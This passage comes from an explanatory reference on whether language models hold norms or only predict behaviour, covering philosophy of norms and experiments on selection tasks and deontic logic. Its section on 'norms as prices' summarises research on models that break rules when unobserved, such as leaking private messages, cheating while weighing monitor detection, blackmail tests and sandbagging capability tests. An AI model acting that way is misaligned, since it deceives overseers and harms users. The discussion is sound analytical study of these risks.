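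Bicchieri mentions a culture in which many people condemn bribery and the law forbids it, but bribes are common and people tolerate them. Suppose that in one town 80 of every 100 people applying for a building permit slip the clerk some money, and 90 of the 100 think that nobody should. Someone who only predicts behaviour and someone who holds the norm against bribery agree about what will happen and disagree about everything else:

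| Question | Predictor of behaviour | Holder of the norm |
|---|---|---|
| Will the next applicant pay? | Probably (80%) | Probably (80%) |
| An applicant pays. Was that a mistake? | No, it was the likely outcome | Yes, he shouldn't have |
| An applicant refuses. Was that a mistake? | It was a surprise | No, she was right |
| Next year 95 in 100 pay. What changes? | The forecast | The forecast, but not the verdict |

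The first stage of a language model's training measures error as −log *P*, which follows the predictor's column. With the probability of a refusal at 0.2 and of a bribe at 0.8, a refusal gives an error of −ln 0.2, or about 1.61, and a bribe gives an error of −ln 0.8, or about 0.22, so the honest applicant produces the larger error.

But language models predict text, and the people of this town write about bribes as well as pay them. A model trained on their letters to the newspaper would learn that most of them call bribery wrong. If we asked it whether the next applicant should pay a bribe, it would probably say no, and so would someone who holds the norm against bribery. To find out whether the model holds the norm or only predicts opinion, we would have to see what it does when opinion changes, or when it is applying for a permit itself and the clerk expects a bribe.

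Hart and Bicchieri disagree about whether this town has a social norm against bribery. Hart thought that a social rule exists only where most people conform to it, so the town has no social rule against bribery. Bribery can still be illegal there, just as jaywalking can be illegal where everyone does it, because officials accept the rules that make something a law. For Bicchieri, the town does have a social norm against bribery, even though people aren't following it now, as long as enough of them would stop paying bribes if they expected others to stop and to want them to stop too.

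### Norms as patterns of approval and disapproval

A third account depends on how the townspeople react to bribes. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, treat people as if they had something like a language model in their brains. On this account, people act by completing a pattern, roughly by answering "What does someone like me do in a situation like this?" *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024), an earlier and longer version of the theory, presents this as a useful model, not a description of how people really are.

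The 2026 paper defines norms in terms of conventions and sanctions. A convention is a pattern of behaviour that people reproduce because of precedent, so they would behave differently if they remembered different precedents. A sanction is a word or action that conveys social approval or disapproval. Behaviour is normative when a conventional pattern of sanctioning encourages it or discourages the alternative. The pattern must also be general enough to apply between strangers.

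These sanctions differ from Austin's threats, and they don't have to reach the offender. If you tell a friend that the prime minister has behaved disgracefully, the prime minister won't hear about it, but your friend learns something about how prime ministers should behave. Formally, a sanction is social information that changes which of two actions is more likely. For example, a boy at a funeral may be more likely to tell a joke than to keep quiet, until he hears his aunt gasp at someone else's joke. Leibo and colleagues contrast this with reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from numerical rewards that its designers usually specify. People have to learn from their surroundings that a gasp means disapproval.

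By this definition, the town has no norm against bribery if its people tolerate bribes, whatever they say in a survey. If they laughed at applicants who refused to pay, the town would have a norm of paying bribes.

The theory makes predicting and being bound much more alike, because on this view people predict too, and sanctions make norms binding. A model that changes its behaviour after reading about other people's disapproval is then doing much the same thing as a person. But if an honest applicant's whole town approves of bribes, the theory makes it hard to say what she is right about when she objects. Leibo and colleagues think people often demand reform because of who they take themselves to be. That can explain why she objects, but it doesn't show whether her objection is a good one.

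Leibo and colleagues also argue that basic logical reasoning is normative behaviour. Schools drill pupils in it until some of the steps become automatic, and communities approve of some ways of arguing and disapprove of others. For example, an economist whose paper violates the accepted axioms of rational choice can expect a journal to reject it. Logical skill should therefore vary with context, as manners do. They see this in the Wason task, where people often fail to use *modus tollens* (the step from "if p then q" and "not q" to "not p") with unfamiliar cards, although people commonly use and understand the same step when arguing with someone else.

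This is only weak support for the theory, because every explanation of the Wason task in the first section also predicts that context matters, including those that don't involve sanctions. A sharper prediction would be that people turn over the 7 more often when arguing with someone who asserts the rule than when solving a puzzle alone, even if the rule is still about letters and numbers. Matching bias is also a problem for the theory, because the "not" that helps people choose the right cards doesn't seem to change what anybody approves of.

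The theory also falls short as an account of what makes reasoning correct. It may explain why people feel bound by logic, but it doesn't explain why the 7 is the right card to turn over. A D on the back of the 7 would refute Wason's rule even in a community that disapproved of checking. Leibo and colleagues call their view of rationality descriptive, and they note that some communities, such as scientists, have come to rely on feedback from the physical world.

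### Norms as prices

Holmes's bad man obeys the law only when the penalty for breaking it outweighs the gain. In *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught*, Baum, Binkytė and colleagues (2026) argue that current alignment training, the later stage in which developers reward and penalise a model's behaviour, can't be relied on to produce a model that does better. In an earlier, shorter paper, *Norms at a Price*, Baum, Binkytė and Jahn (2026) argued that such training can't distinguish a model that always complies from one that complies only when someone might notice. *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught* adds that training often favours the second model, and that a model may break a rule even when the violation is sure to be noticed.

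Their argument begins with the reward, which they take to be the only way that this training can teach a norm. A reward is a number, so it can represent a rule only as a cost for breaking it. Training can impose the cost only when a person or a program notices the violation. A model that weighs gains against costs will therefore break the rule whenever

gain from breaking the rule > chance of detection × penalty

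For example, suppose breaking a rule brings a gain of 10 and carries a penalty of 50. If the chance of detection is 10%, the expected penalty is 5, which is less than the gain, so the model breaks the rule. At 30%, the expected penalty is 15, so the model keeps the rule. The behaviour changes at 20%, where the expected penalty equals the gain.

Better detection solves only part of the problem, because even if every violation were noticed and drew the penalty of 50, one that gained 60 would still be worthwhile. Developers can raise the penalty when they see this happen in training, but after release the model may encounter violations that offer larger gains than any in training.

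Baum and colleagues give the example of an AI agent that negotiates a deal by email and has been told never to reveal private messages. One version of the agent never reveals them, and the other reveals them only when nobody would notice. If reviewers read everything, both versions behave well and get the same reward. If reviewers miss a leak that rescues a stalled deal, the second version is rewarded for closing the deal and the first gets nothing. If nobody scores the negotiation, it has no effect on training. So training sometimes favours the second version but never the first. The second version's advantage grows with what they call goal pressure, which is how strongly training rewards finishing the task over admitting that it can't be done.

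Many developers also give their models written rules. Baum and colleagues reply that training determines how a model uses these rules too. A model that treats a rule as authoritative and one that follows it only when doing so is advantageous will behave alike whenever someone would notice a violation.

### Norms that rule reasons out

The contrast in this argument comes from Joseph Raz, a legal philosopher who studied under Hart. Raz thought that some reasons are about other reasons. In one of his examples, Colin has promised his wife to make decisions about their son's schooling based only on what is good for the boy. A private school would cost so much that Colin couldn't afford to stop work and write the book he wants to write. That would normally be a good reason to choose a state school, but his promise is a reason not to act on it, which Raz called an exclusionary reason.

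Heuer (2023) explains in *The Point of Exclusionary Reasons* that Raz treats some obligations as "protected" reasons. A protected reason combines an ordinary reason to do something with an exclusionary reason, which is a reason not to act on certain reasons against doing it. Such an obligation doesn't have to be strong. For example, an elderly relative's urgent need for help can override a promise to meet a friend for lunch.

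So excluding a reason is different from attaching a very large penalty to acting on it. The relative's emergency defeats the promise, but an invitation to a slightly better lunch isn't supposed to count against it at all. In the email case, Baum and colleagues say that closing the deal is no reason to reveal a private message, although a threat to someone's safety might be. In the numerical example, the gain of 10 would never enter the calculation, and the chance of detection would make no difference.

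Himma (2024), in *The Practical Otiosity of Exclusionary Reasons*, argues that deliberation never requires exclusionary reasons. Other critics think that Raz's examples involve only ordinary reasons of different weights. If these critics are right, people weigh their norms too, and models wouldn't be unusual in doing so. But unlike the bad man, a person who weighs her norms could give a promise great weight without caring whether anyone will find out that she broke it.

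The best reply to Baum and colleagues is that, although a reward is a number, a model trained on rewards needn't do sums with it. Parents also teach with smiles and scoldings, and they scold only the lies they notice, yet some children grow into adults who wouldn't consider lying for money. Training strengthens whatever led to the rewarded behaviour, which needn't have been a weighing of gains and losses. A model trained on thousands of stories about keeping secrets may already represent a secret as something one doesn't trade away. Rewards could then strengthen that representation instead of teaching the model to weigh keeping a secret against other benefits.

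Baum and colleagues concede much of this. They say that their claim concerns what training encodes and selects for, and that "something constraint-like might emerge" inside the network. They also accept that the argument about penalties doesn't cover training on documents that explain the norms, because such training doesn't penalize violations. They report that after training on such documents and on stories about ethical AI, some later models from the AI company Anthropic never resorted to blackmail in a test designed to elicit it. But they regard this as evidence only about situations where a violation would be noticed.

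These concessions leave the argument weaker than the claim in its subtitle, that alignment training "cannot instill norms". The paper assumes that an agent chooses by weighing gains against costs, but whether a trained model always does so is in dispute. Two of the paper's points still hold. If finishing a task requires a violation that nobody notices, training favours a model that commits it. And if a model can tell that it's being tested, its good behaviour in the test is poor evidence of how it behaves unobserved. Some models do seem to weigh gains against costs. Baum and colleagues cite one that other researchers had deliberately trained on tasks where cheating was rewarded. In some of its written reasoning, it weighed the gain from cheating against the chance that a monitor would catch it.

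### Truth as the standard for belief

Communities can change their social norms, as when a congregation drops its rule about hats, but they can't make false beliefs correct by deciding that they are. In "Deciding to Believe" (1973), the English philosopher Bernard Williams wrote that beliefs aim at truth, and he used this to explain why we can't believe things at will. If you could give yourself a belief just by deciding to, you could do it whether or not the belief was true. But a belief is supposed to represent how things are, so if you knew you had acquired it this way, you could hardly go on regarding it as a belief.

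Nishi Shah and David Velleman observed in "Doxastic Deliberation" (2005) that when people ask themselves whether to believe something, they end up asking whether it is true. If the barman from the previous section wonders whether to believe that Tom is 21, he soon finds himself wondering whether Tom *is* 21. Shah and Velleman attributed this to the concept of belief, because anyone who thinks of a state of mind as a belief already applies the standard that it is correct only if it is true. That standard doesn't apply to supposing, so the barman can suppose for the sake of argument that Tom is 21 and make no mistake if Tom turns out to be 16.

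The truth norm seems to exclude reasons in something like Raz's way. The profit on a beer may give the barman a reason to hope that Tom is 21, or to avoid asking for his passport. It doesn't seem to be even a weak reason to believe it. (Some philosophers, known as pragmatists, disagree and allow practical reasons for belief.)

The difference between believing and supposing also explains the mistake in belief bias. To judge whether the argument about flying penguins is valid, we have to suppose that everything with wings can fly and see what follows. Someone who calls the argument invalid because penguins can't fly is applying the truth norm to a supposition. They are mistaken even if they care about the truth, because understanding the norm includes knowing that it applies to beliefs and not to suppositions.

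The truth norm can govern a language model's beliefs only if the model has beliefs. Williams discussed a machine that takes in information about its surroundings and prints out statements. He denied that its internal states would be beliefs in the full sense, because the machine couldn't keep its beliefs to itself or say something it didn't believe. Current language models are less clearly limited in this way. Baum and colleagues cite findings that some of them deliberately do badly on capability tests to avoid the consequences of doing well, which at least looks like insincerity.

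Murray Shanahan, a computer scientist at Imperial College London, gave a different reason for doubt in *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022). He argued that a system has beliefs about the world, in the full sense, only if it can revise them in response to evidence from the world, and that a bare language model only continues text. Like Natarajan's premise about training data, this objection is weaker against models that search the web or run code.

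In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann thought that a model trained on prediction could still have beliefs, since keeping track of what is true might help it predict text, just as it may have helped our ancestors survive. But they tested two methods of reading a model's beliefs from its internal activity and found that both failed in basic ways, for instance with negated statements.

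It is also unclear whose beliefs they would be. The same model can write as a geographer and as someone who thinks the Earth is flat. We might attribute beliefs to the assistant character that later training encourages, or count as beliefs only the information the model relies on in every role.

Shah and Velleman held that a state counts as a belief only if something regulates it for truth, for instance by making it respond to evidence. This suggests a way to narrow the dispute. The first stage of training mostly regulates a model's internal states to match what people wrote, while later training with automatic checks regulates some of them for correctness. On a functionalist view, then, a model might have beliefs about arithmetic, where a program can check its answers, but nothing quite like beliefs about a disputed battle. Accuracy alone wouldn't make truth binding, though, since the model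 would also have to treat its false beliefs as mistakes.

### Five marks of normative weight

The working list below is this reference's own, though it draws on all of these accounts. The more of the listed marks a consideration has, the stronger its claim to normative weight for a reasoner, human or machine.

1. *It is independent of how common the behaviour is.* The verdict on bribes stays the same when the number of payers rises from 80 in 100 to 95. Conventions such as driving on the right are an exception, because what other people do is the reason for following them. Bicchieri's norms are a partial exception, since people may stop complying when others do while still thinking that everyone should comply.

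2. *The reasoner treats departures as mistakes.* She corrects or criticises them, including her own, and doesn't just find them surprising. The criticism has to affect what she does later, because apologies are easy to imitate.

3. *It holds when compliance is costly or unobserved.* A rule that the reasoner breaks at a 10% chance of detection and keeps at 30% looks like a price. A single lapse proves little, though, since people who sincerely hold a norm sometimes give in to temptation. What they do afterwards, especially if nobody has noticed, is better evidence.

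4. *It takes precedence over some considerations instead of being summed with them.* Making the deal ten times larger doesn't make it any more acceptable to reveal the private message, but a threat to someone's safety may do so at once. We can test for this by increasing the gain a little at a time and seeing whether the reasoner gives way at some point.

5. *The reasoner applies it where it is relevant and sets it aside where it is not.* She rejects the claim that penguins can fly but accepts that it follows from the premises. She would stop a 20-year-old from buying beer where the drinking age is 21 and serve him where it is 18. A model that refused to discuss beer with anyone would never break the rule in either place, but it would lack this mark.

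## Experiments on reasoning about social rules

Most experiments on language models and social rules test whether a model can work out what would break a rule, which is more basic than these five marks. Later researchers usually start from an experiment by Lampinen and colleagues. They released a first version in 2022, then rewrote the problems so that people and models could answer the same ones, and *PNAS Nexus* published the new version in 2024.

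They gave the selection task to five models. Chinchilla and two sizes of Google's PaLM 2, M and L, had only learned to predict or fill in text. Flan-PaLM 2 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 had also had training in following instructions. Lampinen and colleagues wrote about a dozen new rules of each of three kinds, because a model's training text might contain the published ones:

- *Realistic:* skydivers must have a parachute. A sentence of context explains that a trip organiser is checking the clients' equipment.
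- *Arbitrary:* "if the cards have a plural word then they must have a positive emotion". There is no context.
- *Nonsense:* "if the cards have more bem, then they have less stope".

The models had to choose exactly two of the four cards, as the human participants did. They didn't write their answers. Instead, the researchers took every possible answer, such as "You need to flip over the ones showing 'beer' and '16'", and measured how much more probable the problem made it:

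score = log *P*(answer | instructions and problem) − log *P*(answer | instructions alone)

The subtraction corrects for the fact that some sentences are more probable than others whatever the question. Suppose that giving the model the problem raises the log-probability of "beer and 16" from −14 to −10 and that of "beer and 25" from −10 to −9. The scores are 4 and 1, so "beer and 16" counts as the model's choice, even though "beer and 25" is still more probable.

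All five models did better on realistic rules than on arbitrary ones. The difference was statistically significant for Chinchilla, PaLM 2-L and GPT-3.5, and marginal for PaLM 2-M and Flan-PaLM 2. Converting the paper's regression results into percentages gives a rough idea of its size, here for a typical rule of each kind:

| | Arbitrary rule | Realistic rule |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2-L | 13% | 88% |
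| GPT-3.5 | 11% | 73% |
| Slowest 15% of people | 16% | 38% |

These estimates are very uncertain. For GPT-3.5, the odds of a correct answer were about 22 times higher on realistic rules, but anything from 2 to over 200 times would fit the data. Accuracy also varied a lot from rule to rule, so the averages over all the rules were less extreme than the table suggests.

The scoring method also affected accuracy. Without the subtraction, PaLM 2-L got more than 75% right on every kind of rule, including nonsense rules. But every model that beat chance still did better on realistic rules than on arbitrary ones, so the advantage of realistic rules depends less on the scoring method than the accuracy figures do.

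The models' mistakes were not quite human. People tended to pick the two cards that the rule names, which in the drinking puzzle would be beer and 25. They also sometimes picked both drinks or both ages. Models made fewer mistakes of both kinds, but more often picked the equivalent of the soda drinker together with one of the ages. (This depended partly on the scoring as well. Without the subtraction, some models' errors looked more like people's.)

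### Copying people or predicting believable text

Lampinen and colleagues offer two explanations for the content effect, both based on the training text. The first is that models copy people's bad inferences about strange or unbelievable premises along with the good ones. People also learn from one another, so some of their own reasoning habits may come from imitation. The second is that a model usually predicts the next words better if it lets believability guide its inferences, because most of what people write is believable.

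The models' unusual mistakes are slight evidence against the copying explanation, at least in its simplest form. People also seldom publish their wrong answers to selection tasks, whereas textbooks explain the right ones at length. If models copy bad reasoning, they probably copy it from ordinary arguments rather than puzzles. Lampinen and colleagues suggest changing the training data to see which features produce the effect. For instance, researchers could remove as many fallacious arguments as possible from the training text. The content effect should then shrink if copying causes it, but mostly survive if usefulness does.

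Other researchers have since found content effects in models across a wider range of logical rules, but *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) describes the mechanisms behind these effects as poorly understood.

Neither explanation is specific to social norms, and some of the realistic rules weren't social. One required a farmer's equipment to have petrol if it had an engine, and another required a gardener's flowers to be fertilised. People don't disapprove of leaving a tractor without petrol in the way they disapprove of serving beer to a 16-year-old.

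The researchers also tested two kinds of altered rule, which are at least as informative as the main experiment. One kind, "shuffled" rules, combined halves of different realistic rules, for example "If they are doctors, then they must have a parachute". No society has this rule, and there is no obvious reason for it. Models still did well above chance on shuffled rules, while people did poorly. The PaLM 2 models did even better on them than on the realistic rules.

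The other altered rules contradicted the usual ones. In one example, the rule was that skydivers must have a wetsuit, and "parachute" was still among the cards. The right choices are the skydiver and the person with the parachute, who might be skydiving without a wetsuit. The models performed close to chance on these rules. The wetsuit rule is as clearly an obligation as the realistic one, and a reasoner who judged the puzzle by the stated rule would check both in the same way.

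So the models didn't need the rule to be one that society holds, but they had trouble when it went against common sense. This pattern fits an influence of familiar content better than a special respect for norms. The evidence isn't conclusive, because these models were weak reasoners by later standards.

### Obligations and descriptions

Spencer Seals and Valerie Shalin compared social with non-social rules directly in *Evaluating the Deductive Competence of Large Language Models* (2024). According to Abe and colleagues, Seals and Shalin found that models tended to do better on social rules, though by less than one would expect of people. The models were fairly small and did poorly overall. Abe and colleagues also criticize the study for having no explicit criterion for calling a rule social.

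Their own experiment, from March 2026, classifies rules by their wording. A rule is deontic if it contains an expression such as "must", "need to" or "not allowed", and descriptive if it states a generalisation without one. They wrote 80 problems of each kind and gave them to nine open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Models could choose any number of cards, including none, and an answer counted as correct only if it included all the right cards and no others. Random guessing would therefore be right about once in 16 tries.

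Every model did better on deontic rules. These are the accuracies when the prompt included no worked examples:

| Model | Deontic | Descriptive | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 100.0% | 70.0% | 30.0 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 67.5% | 40.0% | 27.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 98.8% | 60.0% | 38.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 97.5% | 52.5% | 45.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 77.5% | 38.8% | 38.7 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 58.8% | 28.7% | 30.1 |
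| Gemma 3 4B | 17.5% | 12.5% | 5.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 62.5% | 52.5% | 10.0 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 36.2% | 21.2% | 15.0 |

The paper's text gives the largest gap as 41.2 points, but its table includes a gap of 45 points for Qwen3-14B. The gpt-oss and Qwen3 models are reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, but they still showed the gap. Asking the other models to think step by step sometimes widened it. Llama, for example, rose from 62.5% to 83.8% on deontic rules and fell from 52.5% to 45% on descriptive ones.

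Abe and colleagues also tested for matching bias, using rules with and without a "not". For the rule "If the lamp is on, then the visitor must enter the room", the cards to check are the lit lamp and the visitor who stays outside. If the visitor must *not* enter, they are the lit lamp and the visitor who enters. Someone with matching bias ignores the "not" and picks the lit lamp and the entering visitor both times, which is wrong for the first rule and right for the second. Wason originally explained people's errors as a search for cases that support the rule. Someone searching this way would also pick the entering visitor for the first rule, but would switch to the visitor who stays outside for the second.

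Several models showed matching bias. On deontic rules, gpt-oss-20b picked the card that could reveal a breach of the rule's second half 92.5% of the time when the rule named it and 47.5% when it didn't. The figures were 100% and 47.5% for Llama, and 100% and 25% for OLMo. But gpt-oss-120b and both Qwen3 models always picked this card on deontic rules, whether or not the rule named it. On descriptive rules, any wrong choices the reasoning models made were more often cards the rule hadn't named.

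### An ambiguity in the card problems

On the descriptive rules, gpt-oss-120b got 24 of the 80 problems wrong. It missed a necessary card in at most four of these. In the others, it chose both necessary cards but also turned over cards it didn't need.

The puzzle's wording may partly explain that. A sample prompt in the paper has the rule "If a symbol is a spiral, then the opposite side is a primary color", with cards showing a spiral, a triangle, red and green. The intended answer is to turn over the spiral and green cards. But the prompt doesn't say that every card has a symbol on one side and a colour on the other. If the triangle had a spiral on its back, the card would break the rule, because a triangle isn't a primary colour. A careful reader should therefore turn over the triangle as well. On the 20 descriptive rules without a "not", gpt-oss-120b chose an extra card of this kind eight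 times. It never did so on deontic rules, where this ambiguity hardly arises because nobody would expect a card about a rainy day to have a sunny day on its back.

Something similar happens with the rule that if a card does not show a musical note, the opposite side does not contain a word for a feeling. Both gpt-oss models lost the point because they turned over a card that read "Fast" as well as the two intended cards. But that card's visible side doesn't show a musical note, so the rule, taken literally, applies to it.

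Some of the 30-point gap for gpt-oss-120b may reflect a literal reading of badly specified cards rather than weaker reasoning about descriptions. Adding one sentence to the prompt would test this. That explanation doesn't fit all the models, though. On descriptive rules, one card could show the second half of the rule to be false. Gemma 3 27B picked that card 80% of the time when the rule named it and 5% of the time when it didn't, which looks like matching bias.

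### Obligation and familiarity

A larger problem with Abe and colleagues' comparison is that the two kinds of rule differ in more than the word "must". Their descriptive rules pair unrelated things, such as multiples of 3 and musical instruments. Some of their deontic rules are familiar, such as the rule that a nurse must wear gloves if blood is spilled. A model might do better on the nurse rule because the rule states an obligation, or because the model's training data contains a lot of text about nurses and gloves.

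The paper's appendices show that familiarity isn't the whole explanation either. Besides the lamp rule, they include two others that no reader will have met before. A guard must unlock the door if it is sunny, and a lawyer needs to file a document with the court if the car is not in front of the building. The researchers also made three-quarters of the deontic rules by adding "not" to one or both halves of the others. Adding it to the second half of the nurse rule bans gloves when blood is spilled, the reverse of hospital practice. Since gpt-oss-120b got every deontic problem right, it presumably handled rules like this one, unlike the older models that were asked to check skydivers for wetsuits.

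Besides imposing obligations, the deontic rules are all about people doing ordinary things, while the descriptive rules are about symbols on cards. This leaves three factors to separate: whether the rule obliges anyone, whether its two halves are familiar together, and whether it is about everyday life.

| | Rule states an obligation | Rule describes |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday, familiar | If blood is spilled, the nurse must wear gloves. *Tested by both groups* | If a shop is closed, its lights are off. *Not tested* |
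| Everyday, unfamiliar | If the lamp is on, the visitor must enter the room. *Tested by both groups* | If the lamp is on, the visitor is in the room. *Not tested* |
| Symbols on cards | If a card has a plural word, it must have a positive emotion. *Lampinen and colleagues* | If a number is prime, the opposite side has a lowercase letter. *Abe and colleagues* |

We need results for the two empty cells. If models find a breach of the lamp rule more easily when the visitor must enter than when he just tends to be there, the obligation is helping. If they do equally well on both, the advantage comes from the everyday setting. Cosmides separated these two explanations with her students by using one unfamiliar rule about cassava and tattoos and changing only whether the surrounding story made it a social contract. Researchers could now run the same design on models, using newly invented tribes.

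The conditions that the researchers did test give some hints. Lampinen and colleagues used "must" in their arbitrary rules as well as their realistic and shuffled ones, so the word can't be what made the realistic rules easier. But it's hard to take the arbitrary rules as real obligations, since a card can't be obliged to have anything. Models did better on the shuffled rules than on the arbitrary ones, perhaps because the shuffled rules oblige people or because they mention familiar things, such as doctors and parachutes.

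### From "must" to "may"

Another way to test whether a model understands obligation is to ask what follows from one. Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2025), in *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave five models 640 short problems in deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission. The group overlaps with Abe's. They write O*A* for "*A* is obligatory" and P*A* for "*A* is permitted". In the standard version of this logic, each can define the other:

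P*A* = not O(not *A*): something is permitted if there is no obligation not to do it.

O*A* → P*A*: if something is obligatory, it is permitted.

The task in each problem is to judge whether a conclusion follows from a premise. Some statements agree with common norms, such as "It is not obligatory to eat breakfast". Others conflict with those norms, such as "It is not obligatory to care for your children", or use nonsense words, such as "It is not obligatory to flibbertigibbet".

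GPT-4o got 94.0% right when the content agreed with common norms, 87.3% with nonsense words and 72.3% when the content conflicted with the norms. Part of the gap between agreeing and conflicting content arises because one difficult type of inference never appeared with agreeing content. Without that type, the figures are 94.0%, 90.5% and 77.0%, so accuracy was still 17 points lower when the content conflicted with the norms.

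Two numbers for Phi-4, a smaller model from Microsoft, seem to be swapped in the paper's summary table. The table lists 88.0% on conflicting content and 75.9% on agreeable content, the reverse of the other models' pattern, and Ozeki and colleagues treat Phi-4 as an exception. But their full results, broken down by type of inference, average 88.0% for agreeable content and 75.9% for conflicting content, so Phi-4 probably behaves much like the others.

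"You are not permitted to litter" implies that you must not litter. GPT-4o always accepted inferences of this form when the ban agreed with common norms, but only 45% of the time when it didn't. This resembles the mistake about flying penguins. The task is to work out what would follow if a strange rule were in force, but GPT-4o responds partly as if the task were to judge whether the rule is right. Common norms clearly influence its reasoning here, even though they don't affect which conclusions follow.

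### Whether a model that fails this inference grasps obligation

The step from obligation to permission looks trivial. If you must pay a tax, you are surely allowed to pay it. Yet most of the models often rejected it. They did much better on its contrapositive, which says that if something is not permitted, it is not obligatory. The two are logically equivalent, so anyone who accepts one and rejects the other is inconsistent. These are the accuracies without worked examples:

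| Model | Obligatory, so permitted | Not permitted, so not obligatory |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56.7% | 100.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 38.3% | 81.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.7% | 100.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38.3% | 86.7% |
| Phi-4 | 68.3% | 93.3% |

This is serious on an inferentialist view of concepts like Brandom's, which holds that grasping a concept is largely a matter of knowing what follows from it. If a customs officer told travellers that they must declare their wine, and then denied that they were allowed to declare it, we would wonder what he meant by "must".

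One could reasonably defend the officer, because in conversation "you may" usually suggests that you needn't. For example, if the doors lock at six, a guide who told visitors that they may leave by six would mislead them without saying anything false.

Some of the test's wording makes this worse. It expresses permission in five ways, and one of them is "You can choose to". In its reasoning on one problem, GPT-4o wrote that "You must take care of your health" doesn't imply "You can choose to take care of your health", because the second sentence makes taking care of your health sound optional. Most English speakers would probably agree. If the five wordings were equally common, "can choose to" could account for about 20 points of GPT-4o's 43-point shortfall. When the prompt included one solved example of each type of inference, GPT-4o's score rose to 81.7%, about what we would expect if "can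 choose to" were the only wording still causing errors.

So the failures seem to be better evidence about how models understand "may" than about how they understand "must". When GPT-4o answered directly, it always accepted that a forbidden act is not obligatory, which is the part of the concept that keeps a person from breaking rules. When it reasoned step by step first, it accepted this only 78.3% of the time. The wording may be partly responsible here too, since some problems express a ban as "You cannot choose to". A fairer test would avoid suggesting a choice by asking whether someone who must pay a tax would be doing anything forbidden by paying it. A wrong answer to that would show a much poorer grasp of obligation than the current failures do.

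A puzzle that the Danish philosopher Alf Ross described in 1941 makes scoring even harder. In standard deontic logic, "You must post the letter" implies "You must post the letter or burn it", because *A* always implies "*A* or *B*". People usually reject the inference because the second instruction sounds as if burning the letter would satisfy it. Ozeki and colleagues count rejection as correct. Without examples, GPT-4o rejected such inferences only 40% of the time, and it accepted the step from "You must pay your taxes" to "You must pay your taxes or evade them". A logician could defend that answer, but it wouldn't help someone who wanted to know what the tax office required. With solved examples in the prompt, GPT-4o rejected all of these inferences, but Ozeki and colleagues warn that such improvements may come from matching the pattern of the examples.

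### Norms against certainties

In the same study, Ozeki and colleagues wrote parallel problems about what is certain or possible, such as whether "There's a chance that the Earth's climate is changing" follows if it is established that the climate is changing. Many of these problems are also about everyday matters, so the comparison is not simply between people and symbols, which is the confound in the card problems.

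The advantage for norms was no longer consistent. On syllogisms without worked examples, GPT-4o scored 78.3% on norms and 62.9% on certainties. On the shorter problems, it scored 84.2% on norms and 93.8% on certainties. Three types of short problem exist only for norms, and excluding them raises the norm score to 90.6%, close to the score for certainties. If GPT-4o were generally better at reasoning about norms, it should have scored higher on them in both tasks. This comparison isn't decisive for the selection task, though, because a claim about what is certain differs from a plain description, and none of these problems involves looking for a violation.

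Longer rules are difficult for newer models as well. *DeonticBench* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026) contains 6,232 tasks that require applying explicit legal and policy rules to the facts of a case. A model can attempt them in ordinary language or by translating the statute and the facts into a computer program. On the hardest problems, the best score by any tested model was 44.4% on a set of tax calculations and 46.6 out of 100 on housing law. The housing law score is macro-F1, which weights each possible answer equally, however often it is correct.

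These scores don't contradict gpt-oss-120b's 100%, because the rules it was given were one sentence long, while a tax case can involve many provisions with exceptions to one another. Dou and colleagues also don't compare obligations with descriptions of equal length, so their results can't show whether the word "must" helps a model. The deontic version of the selection task is now too easy to separate the best models. Abe and colleagues tested models from 2024 and 2025, so the gap in the leading models of late 2026 could be smaller, or could have disappeared once the cards were properly described.

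### Finding violations and caring about them

These experiments can't establish that a model treats departures from a rule as mistakes. The question tells the model to look for departures, so it could score high on deontic rules without any loyalty to them. Similarly, a burglar who wants to know whether a guard unlocks the door whenever it is sunny will check the sunny days and the days when the guard left without unlocking it, even though he has no loyalty to the rule.

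The models also had nothing to gain by breaking a rule, and no chance to break one unobserved. These puzzles therefore can't test two of the five marks, whether a norm holds when following it means giving something up and whether it takes precedence over other considerations. It would be easier to add a test of whether the norm holds regardless of how common the behaviour is. We could tell the model that nine visitors in ten ignore the lamp and see whether it still checks the same cards. Passing would show that the model can tell a rule from a regularity. Holding a norm requires that ability, but so does predicting what people who hold norms will say.

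The experiments come closest to testing the fifth mark, applying a norm where it is relevant and setting it aside where it isn't. GPT-4o often failed to set common norms aside when a problem asked it to suppose a strange one. gpt-oss-120b seems to have managed it on the card problems, but it was tested only on obligations and prohibitions. Abe and colleagues left out rules of permission, such as "If the lamp is on, then the visitor is allowed to enter the room", because the right answer is to turn over no cards, since a visitor who stays outside while the lamp is on hasn't broken the rule.

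That makes permission a very good test. The scene is the same as in the lamp rule, so familiarity and everyday content can't explain a difference between the two. A reader who suspects that visitors may enter *only* when the lamp is on might reasonably check the unlit lamp and the visitor who goes in. A model that still picks the lit lamp and the visitor outside is checking everyday rules by their form, regardless of the word "allowed".

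## Experiments in which true beliefs compete with logic

An argument's validity doesn't depend on whether its conclusion is true, so a reasoner who lets the conclusion's truth sway a verdict on validity makes a mistake. In the argument "No dogs are cats; no canines are cats; so some dogs are canines", all three statements are true, but the conclusion doesn't follow. If we replace "canines" with "goldfish", the premises are still true, but the conclusion becomes the false claim that some dogs are goldfish.

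Someone who cares about truth has good reason to reject this form of argument, because it can lead from true premises to a false conclusion. If she accepts the version about canines because she already knows that dogs are canines, she has skipped a check that protects her from false beliefs. So belief bias is weak evidence that a reasoner treats truth as binding. A flat-earther with the same bias would accept bad arguments for a flat Earth. A program with no standards would also show the bias if it had only learned that believable sentences tend to follow "therefore".

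### Puddles, seas and syllogisms

Besides the selection task, Lampinen and colleagues gave their five models two tasks that can set beliefs against logic. They also recruited 625 people in the UK, who each attempted one problem of each kind. Some versions of the problems agreed with common beliefs, some contradicted them, and some used nonsense words.

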